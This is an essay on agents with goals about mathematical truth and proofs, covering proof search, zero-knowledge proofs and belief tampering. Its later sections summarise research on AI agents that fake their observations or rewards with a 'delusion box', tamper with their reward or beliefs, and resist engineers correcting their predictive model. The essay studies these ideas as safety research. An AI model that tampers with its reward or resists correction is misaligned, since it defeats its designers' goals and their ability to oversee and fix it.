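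Heyting later drew a distinction that makes the dispute look partly verbal. He described intuitionistic logic as a logic of knowledge and classical logic as a logic of being, the first concerned with what people know to be true and the second with what is true. A realist can accept the logic of knowledge and add that Heyting's "true" means what everyone else calls "proved". Heyting wouldn't have accepted this, since he thought talk of truth beyond knowledge was meaningless. But Raatikainen finds little argument for that claim beyond Heyting's report that he personally couldn't make sense of the alternative. The view that an agent can make a theorem true also has a consequence that is hard to accept. In 1955 Brouwer gave Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a statement neither true nor false. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994, so on Brouwer's view a theorem about all whole numbers first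 became true in that year.

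## What counts as possessing a proof?

Someone who says "there is a proof of p" could mean that some possible string of symbols is a correct proof of p, or that somebody has written one down. An agent can't change whether a proof exists in the first, abstract sense, but it can sometimes cause one to be written down.

### Abstract and physical existence

Logicians normally use "exists" in the abstract sense. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) follows a definition of proof that goes back to David Hilbert and calls a statement provable if there exists a formal proof that ends with it. "Exists" here means the same as in "there exists an even prime", so the proof doesn't have to be written on paper or stored in a computer.

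Gödel's coding turns "p has a proof in F" into a sentence about numbers, Prov(p). An agent that only wants a proof to exist in the abstract sense therefore has a truth goal about Prov(p). If its acts have no bearing on that sentence, each act has an expected utility of cr(Prov(p)), and the agent has no reason to prefer searching for a proof to doing nothing.

Physical existence is an ordinary state of the world, with a beginning and possibly an end. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem already existed abstractly in 1637, when Fermat wrote his note in the margin of a book, but as far as anyone knows, none existed physically until Wiles finished his in 1994. Destroying every copy would end its physical existence but not its abstract existence. The proof goal concerns physical existence, since it requires the agent to hold the string.

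People can even know that a proof exists in the abstract when nobody has one. In a very simple system, for example, the only way to prove that a number is composite might be to write down two smaller numbers that multiply to give it. By a theorem of Fermat's, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is composite and the system must contain a proof of this. That proof is 7 × 13, but the calculation doesn't give the factors. They are easy to find for 91, but for a number of several hundred digits, finding the factors can be far harder than calculating the remainder, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

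### Searching through every string

The simplest way to get a physical copy is the search described earlier, which applies the checker to every string in order of length and never ends if p has no proof. If the shortest proof is L bits long, the search can take 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 2 checks, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Each extra bit in the shortest proof roughly doubles that number.

A machine that checks a billion billion strings per second would take most of a year to get through every string of up to 83 bits, which is about ten characters of text. Hardly any interesting proofs are that short. Making the machine 10³⁰ times faster would add only about 100 bits, or 12 characters, to the length it could search in the same time. If the machine in Minsky's story searched this way, it would gain almost nothing by turning the solar system into computers.

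Better methods build only strings that already follow the rules, and use experience to choose which steps to try. They can be far faster on the theorems people care about, and a machine that used them might gain much more from extra computers. But probably no method is fast for every sentence. Deciding whether p has a proof in F of at most L symbols is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a machine can check quickly. If a method could always decide this in a number of steps polynomial in L and the length of p, then P would equal NP, and a machine could solve every problem in NP quickly. Most complexity theorists believe that P does not equal NP.

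A search with a fixed length limit always ends, and if it fails, the agent knows that p has no proof that short. But no program can work out from p a limit high enough to guarantee finding a proof if one exists. If a program could, a machine could tell theorems from non-theorems by searching up to that limit. Work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 showed that no machine can do this for systems such as Peano arithmetic.

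If p is true but has no proof in F, as Gödel showed can happen, the proof goal is as hopeless as if p were false. The agent may be able to discover that the goal is hopeless. It can search for proofs of both p and not-p, and if it proves not-p, it knows that a sound F can't prove p. Sometimes a stronger system can also show that F proves neither. In either case, the agent has nothing left to gain, so it becomes indifferent between its acts, like an agent with a truth goal.

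More often the agent won't know. As it rules out longer and longer strings, its credence that a proof exists may fall, but the search alone never brings it to zero. Whether it should stop depends on what else it wants. Suppose finding a proof adds 1 to the agent's utility and each check subtracts 10⁻¹². Checking all the strings of 40 bits would subtract about 1.1, more than the proof would add, so the agent should stop before then. An agent that wants only the proof would have a reason to keep searching forever, even if no proof exists.

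### Files, pointers and understanding

Searching by length also shows that "holds" needs a definition. Suppose an agent A writes every string of up to L bits to a disk without checking any of them. If p has a proof that short, the disk contains it, but A doesn't know where. Specifying one string out of 2ᴸ generally takes L bits, so an index entry that picked out the proof would be as long as the proof.

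A can also describe the proof exactly without storing it. The phrase "the first string that the checker accepts as a proof of p" picks out a single string if p has a proof, and anyone can write the phrase down without doing any mathematics. It would be strange to say that A possesses a proof by having either the disk or the phrase, because A would still have to do nearly all the work of finding one.

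Much depends on the definition of possessing a proof. Suppose, for example, that a mathematician called Bea has found a Lean proof of p and posted the 40-megabyte file on a public server.

| "A holds a proof" means that | A's cheapest way to succeed | Could A lose the proof if Bea deleted her copy? |
|---|---|---|
| A's disk contains one, and A knows where | Download the file | No |
| A has a pointer to one | Save the web address | Yes |
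| A has one and is able to check it | Download the file and install Lean | No |
| A has one and can read and follow it | Study Bea's proof, or look for a simpler one | No |
| A found one itself | Search without looking at Bea's file | No |
| Somebody holds one | Do nothing, because Bea already does | Yes, unless somebody else has a copy |

The file standard is the easiest to test. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), a benchmark paper, applies it to AI agents. In its mathematical task, an agent called Merlin has ten minutes to submit a single Lean file of at most 262,144 bytes. A program called Arthur then checks that the file proves exactly the required statement and that the proof doesn't depend on any axioms, so Merlin can't just assume the answer. Arthur checks only the file, not whether Merlin understands the proof.

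If a pointer to a proof counts as possessing it, saving the address takes even less effort than downloading the proof, but A then depends on Bea's server and has a reason to keep it running. An agent that only needs somebody to hold a proof has a similar reason to protect other people's copies. If Bea had not yet finished her proof, that agent's best plan might have been to pay her to finish it.

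If possessing a proof means being able to check it, an agent also needs software and perhaps a bigger computer. Being able to follow the proof can require far more. Reading the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis at one line per second, without a break, would take more than six months. An agent that has to follow its proof might do better to ignore Bea's file and look for a shorter argument.

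If A has to find the proof on its own, reading Bea's file could make that goal impossible, because A may never be able to discover the argument independently afterward. A would then have reason to pay not to see the file. The rule that free information normally does no harm doesn't apply here, since getting the information can prevent A from achieving the goal.

### Convincing someone without showing them the proof

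Suppose Bea keeps her file secret. If A only needs somebody to hold a proof, A will want to know whether Bea has one, but showing A the file would give the secret away. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) points out that a proof usually contains more knowledge than the fact that the theorem is true. It defines *zero-knowledge proofs* as those that convey nothing beyond the correctness of the statement. Typically they are exchanges of messages between a *prover* and a *verifier*, and they leave a small chance of error. They are not proof objects in the sense used so far.

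The best-known example comes from *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, which Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson first presented in 1986. It concerns graphs, which consist of points (vertices) and lines between them (edges). A *three-coloring* gives each vertex one of three colors so that no edge has the same color at both ends. Any such coloring is a proof that the graph can be three-colored. It is easy to check but can be very hard to find for large graphs.

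Suppose Bea has a three-coloring of a graph with n vertices and m edges, and A knows only the graph. They repeat the following steps:

1. Bea shuffles the three colors at random. For example, everything red might become blue, everything blue green, and everything green red.
2. She puts the new color of each vertex in a box with that vertex's number on it, locks all n boxes and gives them to A without the keys.
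3. A chooses an edge at random and tells Bea which one.
4. Bea gives A the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that edge.
5. A opens them. If they contain two different colors from the three, A goes on to the next round, for which Bea shuffles the colors again. Otherwise A rejects.

If the graph has no three-coloring, then however Bea fills the boxes, at least one edge will fail the test. A picks a failing edge with probability at least 1/m, so Bea's chance of surviving k rounds is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵏ. Goldreich and his coauthors use m² rounds, which makes this chance at most e⁻ᵐ.

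A graph with four vertices and an edge between every pair has six edges and needs four colors, so the best Bea can do with three is to leave one bad edge. She then has a 5/6 chance of getting through one round, about a 16% chance of getting through ten, and about a 1 in 83 million chance of getting through 100. Catching her takes longer on larger graphs. With 100 edges, one of them bad, she would still have a 37% chance of getting through 100 rounds, and it would take about 1,375 rounds to reduce her chance to one in a million.

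An honest Bea reveals nothing about her coloring, because in each round A sees only two different colors chosen at random. Bea has to reshuffle the colors every round. Otherwise, A could ask about one edge after another and piece together the whole coloring.

Goldreich and colleagues make this precise with a *simulator*, a program that produces realistic records of the conversation without knowing any coloring. It guesses which edge A will ask about, puts two different random colors in the boxes at that edge's ends, and fills the other boxes with junk. If A asks about a different edge, the simulator discards that round and tries again. It guesses correctly about once in m tries. When encryption replaces the boxes, no efficient test can distinguish these records from real ones. A therefore can't use the record to persuade a third person, since A could have made it up.

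Manuel Blum presented a faster protocol at the 1986 International Congress of Mathematicians. Blum (1987), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, starts with a *Hamilton cycle*, a closed route along the edges of a graph that visits every vertex exactly once. In each round, Bea puts the vertices into numbered boxes in a random order. She then adds one more box for every pair of them, containing a 1 if an edge joins the pair and a 0 if not, and locks everything. A makes one of two requests at random:

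- Bea opens all the boxes, and A checks that they describe the right graph.
- Bea opens only the n pair boxes that make up her cycle, and A checks that each contains a 1.

If Bea has no Hamilton cycle, she can prepare for either request but not both, so her chance of passing k rounds is at most 1/2ᵏ. After twenty rounds, that chance is below one in a million, whatever the size of the graph. Blum also gives a two-request protocol for three-coloring with the same odds.

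### What an extractor can recover

These calculations show that Bea would probably fail if no coloring existed. But a graph can have a coloring that Bea doesn't know, and A wants to learn whether she has it. Blum argues that a prover who doesn't know a proof has to guess the requests in advance, but he doesn't define "know". Goldreich and his coauthors write that defining what it means for a machine to prove knowledge would be complex and beyond the scope of their paper. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) judge the commonly cited definitions unsatisfactory and propose a better one.

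Their definition uses an *extractor*, a program that can run the prover, stop it and restart it from an earlier point. The prover counts as knowing a proof if the extractor can recover one from it in reasonable time. In the three-coloring protocol, the extractor runs Bea until she has locked the boxes, then saves her state. It queries one edge, records the two colors and restores the saved state, repeating this for all m edges. Bea locked the boxes before hearing any question, so their contents are the same each time. If she answers every question correctly, the extractor ends up with a color for every vertex and different colors at the two ends of every edge, which is a three-coloring.

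A prover that passes a round with probability above 1 − 1/m must sometimes lock the boxes in a way that would let it answer all m questions. Blum's protocol has only two questions. The answer to one shows which vertex is in which box, and the answer to the other shows a cycle through the boxes. Together, the answers give a Hamilton cycle in the original graph.

The general definition allows for provers that succeed only some of the time. Let q be the probability that the prover convinces the verifier that a statement x is true, and let κ be the *knowledge error*, roughly the probability of succeeding by luck. For Blum's protocol, κ is 1/2ᵏ. Whenever q is greater than κ, the extractor must find a proof in an expected number of steps of at most

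|x|ᶜ / (q − κ),

where |x| is the length of the statement and c is a constant. The closer a prover's success rate is to luck, the longer the extractor may take.

A real verifier can't do this to a human prover, because it can ask only one question before Bea changes the colors. So the same protocol can reveal the whole coloring to an extractor and nothing to A. If the prover is a computer program, though, anyone who can save and restore its state can extract whatever it proves it knows.

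This definition sensibly excludes an agent that has only a disk full of every possible string, or a one-line description of the first correct proof, because the agent couldn't answer the verifier's questions without an impossibly long search. An agent with an encrypted file of the proof and the key does hold a proof, as does anyone who could easily work one out. Most people therefore hold a proof that 91 is composite, even if they have never thought about it. The prover doesn't need to understand the proof or to have discovered it, so someone who had stolen Bea's file would pass as easily as Bea.

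Suppose someone answers A's questions by secretly passing them on to Bea and repeating what she says. A will be convinced, although the person A is talking to has no proof. An extractor could recover the proof only if it could restart Bea as well. So the protocol shows only that somebody at the other end holds a proof, which satisfies the last definition in the table but not the others.

### From graphs to theorems

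Blum extends the result to every theorem that has a proof in a standard formal system. Bea chooses a number L larger than the length of her proof. Checking a proof is a computation, so she can mechanically translate the question "does p have a proof shorter than L that the checker accepts?" into a question about a graph. Her proof gives her the answer to the graph problem, and she can then use one of the protocols above.

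According to Blum, the verifier becomes convinced that p has a proof shorter than L, and also that the prover knows one. The second claim is about physical possession rather than abstract existence, at least as the extractor defines possession. Blum's example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which no one would prove for another eight years. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson uses the Riemann hypothesis and observes that the experts would learn nothing about the proof except an upper limit on its length.

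Aaronson adds that the method of Goldreich and his coauthors depends on an unproved cryptographic assumption, because in practice encryption has to replace the locked boxes. In their version, each encrypted message has only one possible decryption, so Bea couldn't change the contents of a box after hearing the question, even if someone broke the encryption. Whoever broke it could read her secret, however.

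Suppose A starts with a credence of 0.5 that Bea has a proof of p. Bea then passes 20 rounds, which a cheater would have only a 1/2²⁰ chance of passing. A's credence that she has a proof rises above 0.999999, and if F is sound, A must be at least as confident of p itself. A has now met even a demanding goal for believing p, but has not received any part of the proof.

The limit L helps A a little, because it guarantees that a search will end. But for a 40-megabyte proof, trying every string would take around 2 to the power of 320 million checks, so the guarantee has no practical value. Learning that somebody has succeeded may be more useful, since A then knows that the problem is worth working on.

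*zkPi*, by Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, applies these ideas to real Lean proofs. It describes a program that takes a Lean theorem and a secret proof and produces a short certificate, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the proof. Anyone can check the certificate without asking the prover questions, so unlike the record of A's conversation with Bea, it can convince third parties. The certificate does reveal which inductive definitions the proof uses. With a limit of four and a half minutes per theorem, the program worked for 57.9% of the theorems in one core Lean library and 14.1% of those in mathlib, a larger library. Speed is a common difficulty for such systems. *Proof verification by polynomial Fingerprinting* (2025) describes existing tools for certifying that a program ran correctly as very slow, because they encode everything the hardware did during the run.

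An agent that holds only one of these certificates does not have a proof of p in F, since nobody can feasibly turn the certificate back into the Lean proof. But if the designers defined the proof goal loosely, as holding "a short string that shows p is true", the certificate might count. It would be a weaker guarantee than a proof, because Laufer and colleagues promise only that making a valid certificate without knowing a proof would take an infeasible amount of computing. Strings that pass the test for false sentences generally exist, and the user is protected because nobody can find them.

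In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a result without publishing the method. The secret was a circuit rather than a proof, and it forms part of a quantum algorithm for breaking the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. The claim in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) begins "we possess" and then specifies the circuit's size and what it computes. The team committed to a specific circuit by publishing its hash, a digital fingerprint that would change if the circuit did. A program then tested the circuit on 9,000 random inputs, which it generated from the circuit so that nobody could simply choose easy ones. A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would pass 9,000 independent tests with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

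The first version had a flaw. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that a team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan exploited the flaw to "prove" that an algorithm with no Toffoli gates, the basic logical operations being counted, could break the encryption. No such algorithm can exist, so anyone who trusted the certificate would have wrongly believed that somebody possessed one. Google and its colleagues corrected the flaw in April, but by Bischoff's account their own algorithm didn't stay secret for long.

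## Which of the goals can be met by tampering with beliefs?

Suppose a father has strong evidence that his son is dead, and a hypnotist offers to make him believe that the son is alive. The philosopher Bernard Williams used this case in his 1973 essay "Deciding to Believe" to separate two things the father might want. The hypnotist can help if the father only wants to believe that his son is alive, but not if he wants his son to be alive, because hypnosis has no effect on whether the son is alive.

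Suppose a hypnotist could make an agent believe a conjecture p. An agent with a belief goal would get everything it wanted. Hypnosis doesn't change whether p is true, so it wouldn't help an agent with a truth goal. An agent with a proof goal might come to believe that it had a proof, but it still wouldn't have one. The hypnotist would produce the same credence whether p was true or false, so an agent with an accuracy goal would end up accurate only by luck.

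The father could pay for a search party that might save his son's life. The agent with a truth goal has nothing useful to do, so it is as indifferent to hypnosis as to everything else, and turns it down only if hypnosis has some drawback.

### One choice under four goals

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 in p and can do nothing, search for a proof, or alter itself so that its credence in p becomes 1. Searching and self-alteration each reduce the agent's utility by 0.001. The search succeeds with probability 0.3, never produces a faulty proof, and can't produce a disproof. The table shows the expected utility of each act, based on the agent's beliefs before it acts.

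| Goal | Do nothing | Search | Alter itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth goal | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| Proof goal | 0 | 0.299 | −0.001 |
| Belief goal, threshold 0.99 | 0 | 0.299 | 0.999 |
| Accuracy goal, squared error | −0.090 | −0.087 | −0.101 |

An agent with a truth goal expects 0.9 whatever it does, so it picks the act that carries no penalty. Altering its beliefs would make it certain of p, but it knows beforehand that this certainty would have nothing to do with whether p is true.

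An agent with a proof goal gets 1 if it ends up holding a proof. Searching gives it a 0.3 chance of that, so it can expect 0.3 minus the penalty for searching. Altering its credence doesn't put a proof in its memory, so it would lose 0.001 and gain nothing.

If the agent's goal is to believe p, doing nothing fails because its credence of 0.9 is below the threshold. A successful search raises the credence to 1. A failed one lowers it to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.857, which is also below the threshold, so searching succeeds only 30% of the time. Altering the belief always succeeds. It would be better than even a search that was certain to find a proof if p was true, since the agent gives p only a 0.9 chance of being true and such a search would be worth 0.899. With the search in the table, the agent would prefer searching only if altering the belief reduced the payoff by more than 0.701.

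For the accuracy goal, the agent loses the square of the distance between its credence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. If it does nothing, its expected loss is

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.090.

The loss is zero after a successful search. If the search fails, the credence is 0.857 and the expected loss is about 0.122. Multiplying that loss by the 0.7 probability of failure gives 0.086, and adding the cost of searching gives 0.087, slightly better than doing nothing. Altering the belief gives a loss of 0 if p is true and 1 if it is false, so the expected loss is 0.100 plus the cost.

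The agent chooses to alter itself only under the belief goal, because only that goal's success depends on the credence alone. The other three also depend on p or on whether the agent has a proof, and the alteration changes neither.

A belief goal can also make an agent avoid evidence. If the threshold were 0.88 instead of 0.99, the agent would already have met its goal, and a search would have a 70% chance of lowering its credence to 0.857, so the agent would do better not to search. The theorem that free information never lowers expected utility doesn't apply, because it assumes that information affects the agent's utility only by affecting its choices.

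Without tampering, the agent could still choose which evidence to look at, or which agreeable informants to ask. But as long as it updates correctly, its expected credence stays at 0.9, so its chance of reaching 0.99 is at most 0.9/0.99, or about 0.909. It would achieve this maximum by selecting evidence that raises its credence to exactly 0.99 with that probability and lowers it to 0 otherwise. The limit doesn't apply if the agent alters its credence directly.

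### Believing p, believing the truth and knowing it

People who say they want to settle a question may want any of several things, some of which can be achieved by tampering with beliefs. The next table uses the same three acts. A belief counts as *knowledge* here only if it rests on a proof or on something else suitably connected to the truth.

| Goal | Do nothing | Search | Alter itself |
|---|---|---|---|
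| Be sure either way (credence at least 0.99 or at most 0.01) | 0 | 0.299 | 0.999 |
| Be sure of whichever of p and not-p is true | 0 | 0.299 | 0.899 |
| Know whether p | 0 | 0.299 | −0.001 |
| Accuracy goal, absolute error | −0.180 | −0.172 | −0.101 |

An agent that just wants to be sure and doesn't care what the answer is tampers as readily as one with a belief goal. More surprisingly, an agent that wants to be sure of the truth also prefers altering itself to searching. It already thinks p is 90% likely, so making itself certain of p has a 90% chance of making it certain of a truth. Under this goal, a credence of 0.9 earns no credit, and there is no extra penalty for being confidently wrong. If being sure of a falsehood carried a penalty of more than 6 units, the agent would search instead.

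Accuracy goals differ in the same way, depending on how they measure error. If the loss is the plain distance between credence and truth, an agent with credence 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Moving to 1 reduces it to 0.1, so the agent has a reason to exaggerate its confidence. Squared error removes that reason. If an agent with credence c moves it to x without new evidence, its expected squared error rises from c(1 − c) by (x − c)², which is zero only when x = c. In the example, the increase is 0.1² = 0.01, which is why the expected loss goes from 0.090 to 0.100 before the cost. A designer who wants an accurate agent therefore has to choose the measure of error carefully.

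Wanting to know whether p is the safest of the wishes in the table, but it needs a careful definition too. Nissan-Rozen (2025), in *Wanting to know whether*, argues that it isn't the agent's overall desire for "I know that p or I know that not-p". It is the agent's expected conditional desire for knowing the truth about p, given the truth. One way to write this is

cr(p) × D(know p, given p) + cr(not-p) × D(know not-p, given not-p),

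where D measures how much better knowing would be than not knowing.

An agent with a truth goal shows why the difference matters. By Nissan-Rozen's definition, this agent has no desire to know whether p, because knowing adds nothing to its utility whether p is true or false. This agrees with the earlier result that information is worth nothing to it. The news "I will know whether p" still has a desirability of 1, compared with 0.9 for no news, which could be mistaken for a desire to know. The desirability is higher because, in the example, the agent can come to know whether p only by proving p, so the news implies that p is true.

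The formula also covers people who would welcome one answer and dread the other. Suppose a mathematician has built her career on p. Knowing would be worth 1 to her if p is true and −5 if it is false. If her credence in p is 0.9, she wants to know, since 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If it is 0.8, she would rather not find out, since 0.8 − 1 = −0.2.

One might also simply want one's beliefs to be true. Wrenn's *A Puzzle About Desire* reports a proposal by Ernest Sosa and Bernard Williams that wanting the truth about p is wanting two conditionals to hold: if p is true, I believe p, and if p is false, I believe not-p. Sosa requires both conditionals. An agent that only wanted to avoid false beliefs could succeed through tampering, by giving up all its opinions, and one that only wanted not to miss any truths could do so by making itself believe everything.

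Wrenn then shows that the wish to avoid false beliefs leads to a puzzle. Someone might check the 1966 counterexample to Euler's conjecture and still wish the conjecture were true. The argument rests on three assumptions about an ideally rational person: she knows what she believes, she wants to believe a thing only if it is true, and if she wants "if A, then B" and knows A, she wants B. So she wants "if I believe the conjecture is false, then it is false", and she knows that she believes it is false. She must therefore want it to be false. But she also wants it to be true, and a rational person doesn't fully want both. It would follow that no rational person could wish for something they believe to be false, which can't be right.

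Replacing all-or-nothing desires with degrees of desire doesn't solve the problem. If she is certain that the conjecture is false, its desirability depends on probabilities conditional on its being true. She gives that a probability of zero, and the standard theory leaves such conditional probabilities undefined. Likewise, if an agent has set its credence in p to exactly 1, the theory no longer defines how bad it would be for that agent if p were false.

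Wrenn suggests that a person who wants something compares a hypothetical situation with it to one without it, and prefers the first. Robert Stalnaker's work on counterfactuals supplies conditional probabilities that are defined even when the condition has probability zero. The comparison therefore works well for someone who is certain of being in pain and wants not to be. It is harder to apply to Euler's conjecture, which is true in no possible world, so the comparison seems to need the "impossible worlds" described earlier.

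The puzzle arises because wanting belief and fact to match leaves open which of them should change. Facts about primes are fixed, so only the belief can change. But an agent that wants to predict its own output accurately could predict that it will output 7 and then output 7 to make the prediction true.

### Can people do this to themselves?

The agent in the example can set its credence to 1, which people don't seem able to do. Bernard Williams thought this was no accident. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a Harvard seminar, finds two arguments in his essay. The first is that if I could acquire a belief just by willing it, I would know beforehand that I could acquire it whether or not it was true. It is then unclear how I could think of the result as a belief, since a belief is supposed to represent reality. The second is that after the choice, I would have to regard something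 as true while knowing that I had adopted it regardless of its truth.

Neither argument rules out slower methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) reports that most contemporary philosophers deny that people can control their beliefs directly but widely accept that they have some indirect control. People can change what they read, whom they spend time with and which evidence they attend to. Blaise Pascal advised those who wanted to believe in God but couldn't to attend mass and take holy water. The article treats control over credences as a separate question that philosophers have explored less.

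One honest way to control a belief indirectly is to change the fact it is about. If I want to believe that the lights are on, I can switch them on. This isn't tampering, because the belief changes as a result of the fact changing. But an agent can't change whether a sentence about primes is true, so if it wants to raise its credence in such a sentence p, it has to either tamper or look for evidence, which may point the other way.

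Bernard Williams also held that the roundabout methods work only with self-deception, because people have to forget how they came by the belief. Cook's *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception* offers a counterexample. Nick is an ambitious biology student at a fundamentalist college who believes in creationism and takes scripture as the final authority on disputed questions. He thinks this belief will ruin his career, and he doesn't want to live as a hypocrite, so he decides to believe in evolution. He goes to Harvard for graduate school, expecting that his teachers' prestige, social pressure and the strain of constantly using evolutionary assumptions will change his mind. Six years later he accepts the theory and remembers the whole plan, but he now thinks his old reasons for rejecting evolution were bad.

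The plan works because it changes Nick's standards of evidence along with his belief. Cook adds that it would work even if the theory Nick ended up with were false, since an evolutionary biologist with a strong enough motive could have become a creationist in the same way. Before the change, Nick can explain away his later opinions as products of ignorance and social pressure, and afterwards he can do the same with his earlier ones.

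A computer program might store its credence in p as a number that it can overwrite. But if it later recalculates the number from its evidence, it will get 0.9 again. To make the change last, it would have to do what Nick did and change how it weighs evidence, for example by treating a trillion confirmed cases as conclusive. Setting the credence to exactly 1 may also last, at least for an agent that updates by the standard rule, which replaces cr(p) with cr(p and e)/cr(e) after evidence e. When cr(p) is 1, this fraction is always 1. In either case, asking the agent afterward whether p is true would not reveal the tampering, because it would sincerely answer yes.

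### The delusion box

Theorists of artificial agents have mostly studied a related trick, in which the agent controls what it sees. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. Every observation passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to replace it with anything. They ask what four idealized agents would do with the box, assuming the agents have unlimited computing power and can learn that the box exists.

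A *reinforcement-learning* agent tries to maximize a numerical reward that arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose r is the average reward it could expect without the box. Once the agent's probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), it starts using the box if it hasn't already. For r = 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

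A *goal-seeking* agent gets utility once, when its observations satisfy some condition, and prefers this to happen soon. It has the box produce the shortest series of observations that meets the condition. A *prediction-seeking* agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly, so it has the box produce something perfectly predictable. Both agents stop observing the world, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can change only its reward and keep receiving its other observations.

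The exception is a *knowledge-seeking* agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. A box that shows only what the agent has chosen can't help it rule out anything about the world outside the box, so the ideal version of this agent doesn't consistently use the box. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems, although parts of the reasoning are mathematical.

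For a conjecture, the goal-seeking agent would be one whose goal is to see the word "accepted" on the screen of a proof checker. It would have the box display the word, and so meet a goal about observations without fooling itself. The agent knows that it programmed the box, so seeing "accepted" gives it no evidence about p, and its credence stays at 0.9 if it updates correctly. An agent with a belief goal would gain nothing from the box unless it could also forget having programmed it, or change how it learns from what it sees.

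The agent also has reasons to act after tampering. Ring and Orseau consider a version of the problem where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can then give itself full reward as long as its code stays intact, so in a simple case it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. A belief goal that has to stay satisfied could have a similar effect. Once the agent had set its credence to 1, the main remaining threat would be someone changing it back.

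### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes to avoid the delusion box by calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its history of actions and observations. It then computes its utility from the state of the environment in that model, rather than directly from its observations. The history has to include its actions because otherwise the model couldn't represent that an observation came from the agent's own tampering.

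One example has three on/off variables that usually run through a repeating cycle of seven patterns. At each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever its action matches the hidden third. It can also replace what it sees with values it chooses, but then it stops noticing the random slips, loses track of the cycle, and guesses the hidden variable less accurately. So it leaves its observations alone. In a second example, the agent has to predict a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. It can expect to be right 87.5% of the time if it watches, but only 50% if it blinds itself.

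Hibbard generalizes from these examples that agents of this kind will want accurate estimates, but acknowledges that two examples are not a proof. Both agents, like the earlier one that had to choose between building X and Y, must choose an act that fits the facts. An agent with a truth goal doesn't have to do this, so it has no reason either to deceive itself or to keep its beliefs accurate.

Randomness in the environment also matters. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. Mathematics is similar, since an agent that has established p never needs to check whether p is still true. But a physical copy of a proof can decay or disappear, so an agent that wants to keep one still needs to check on it.

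An agent with a proof goal would see no value in giving itself an easily satisfied belief goal if it judged the change by its present goal, because it would expect to end up with no proof. Hibbard proves more generally that an agent won't rewrite its utility function if it judges the rewrite by its present utility function and changes itself only for a strict improvement. The proof also assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program.

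The method depends on the agent finding in its model what the designer had in mind. The designer has to describe the goal before the agent has learned anything, and the description may match nothing in the model, or the wrong thing. In a separate note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard observes that agents with inaccurate models will also fail in much simpler ways than self-delusion, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

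### Rewards computed from beliefs

Hibbard's proposal can sound as if it gives the agent a belief goal, since it bases the agent's utility on its beliefs about the world. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) work out when such an agent would want to tamper. They use diagrams with an arrow from each variable to whatever it influences. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its reward.

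They illustrate the problem with an agent in a small grid that should move diamonds into a goal area. Its reward depends on the number of diamonds it sees there, but it can also add fake diamonds to its own view, like taping pictures to a camera lens. If the reward is based on the latest image, fake diamonds count as much as real ones. If the reward is based on the agent's belief about where the diamonds are, the fakes need not count, because the agent has good reason to keep track of the real ones. It needs to know where they are to predict what it will see if the fakes are removed.

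This fix moves the problem to the agent's beliefs. The agent forms them with a *predictive model*, which turns past actions and observations into expectations about the future. If the agent could improve its reward by changing this model, it would be tampering with its beliefs instead of its camera. The solution is for the agent to evaluate each possible history by what its current model would conclude from it, rather than by what the agent would believe after changing itself.

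To apply this to p, suppose the agent gets 1 if its *present* way of forming beliefs would give p a credence of at least 0.99 in light of everything that happens. Finding a proof meets that standard, but overwriting its credence doesn't, because the overwriting isn't new evidence for p by the present method. Doing nothing, searching and altering are then worth 0, 0.299 and −0.001, the same as for the proof goal. The agent still wants to be confident of p, but it now has to become confident in a way its present self would accept. It could still be selective about evidence, up to the limit of about 0.909.

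The agent may also care about what happens to its predictive model later, since the model will guide its later actions. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two designs:

- An agent that takes such changes into account may want to preserve its present model, so that its future self keeps pursuing the same thing. It might then resist when engineers try to correct a mistake in the model.
- An agent that ignores them plans as if its present model will choose all its future actions. It has no reason either to change the model or to protect it.

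The second result requires that the reward function stay fixed and that the predictive model be "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The model is not private if other people can read it and respond to what they find. For example, a company might give more computers to any agent whose credence in p was above 0.99. Even an agent with a proof goal would then have a reason to raise its credence, because it could use the computers to search for a proof.

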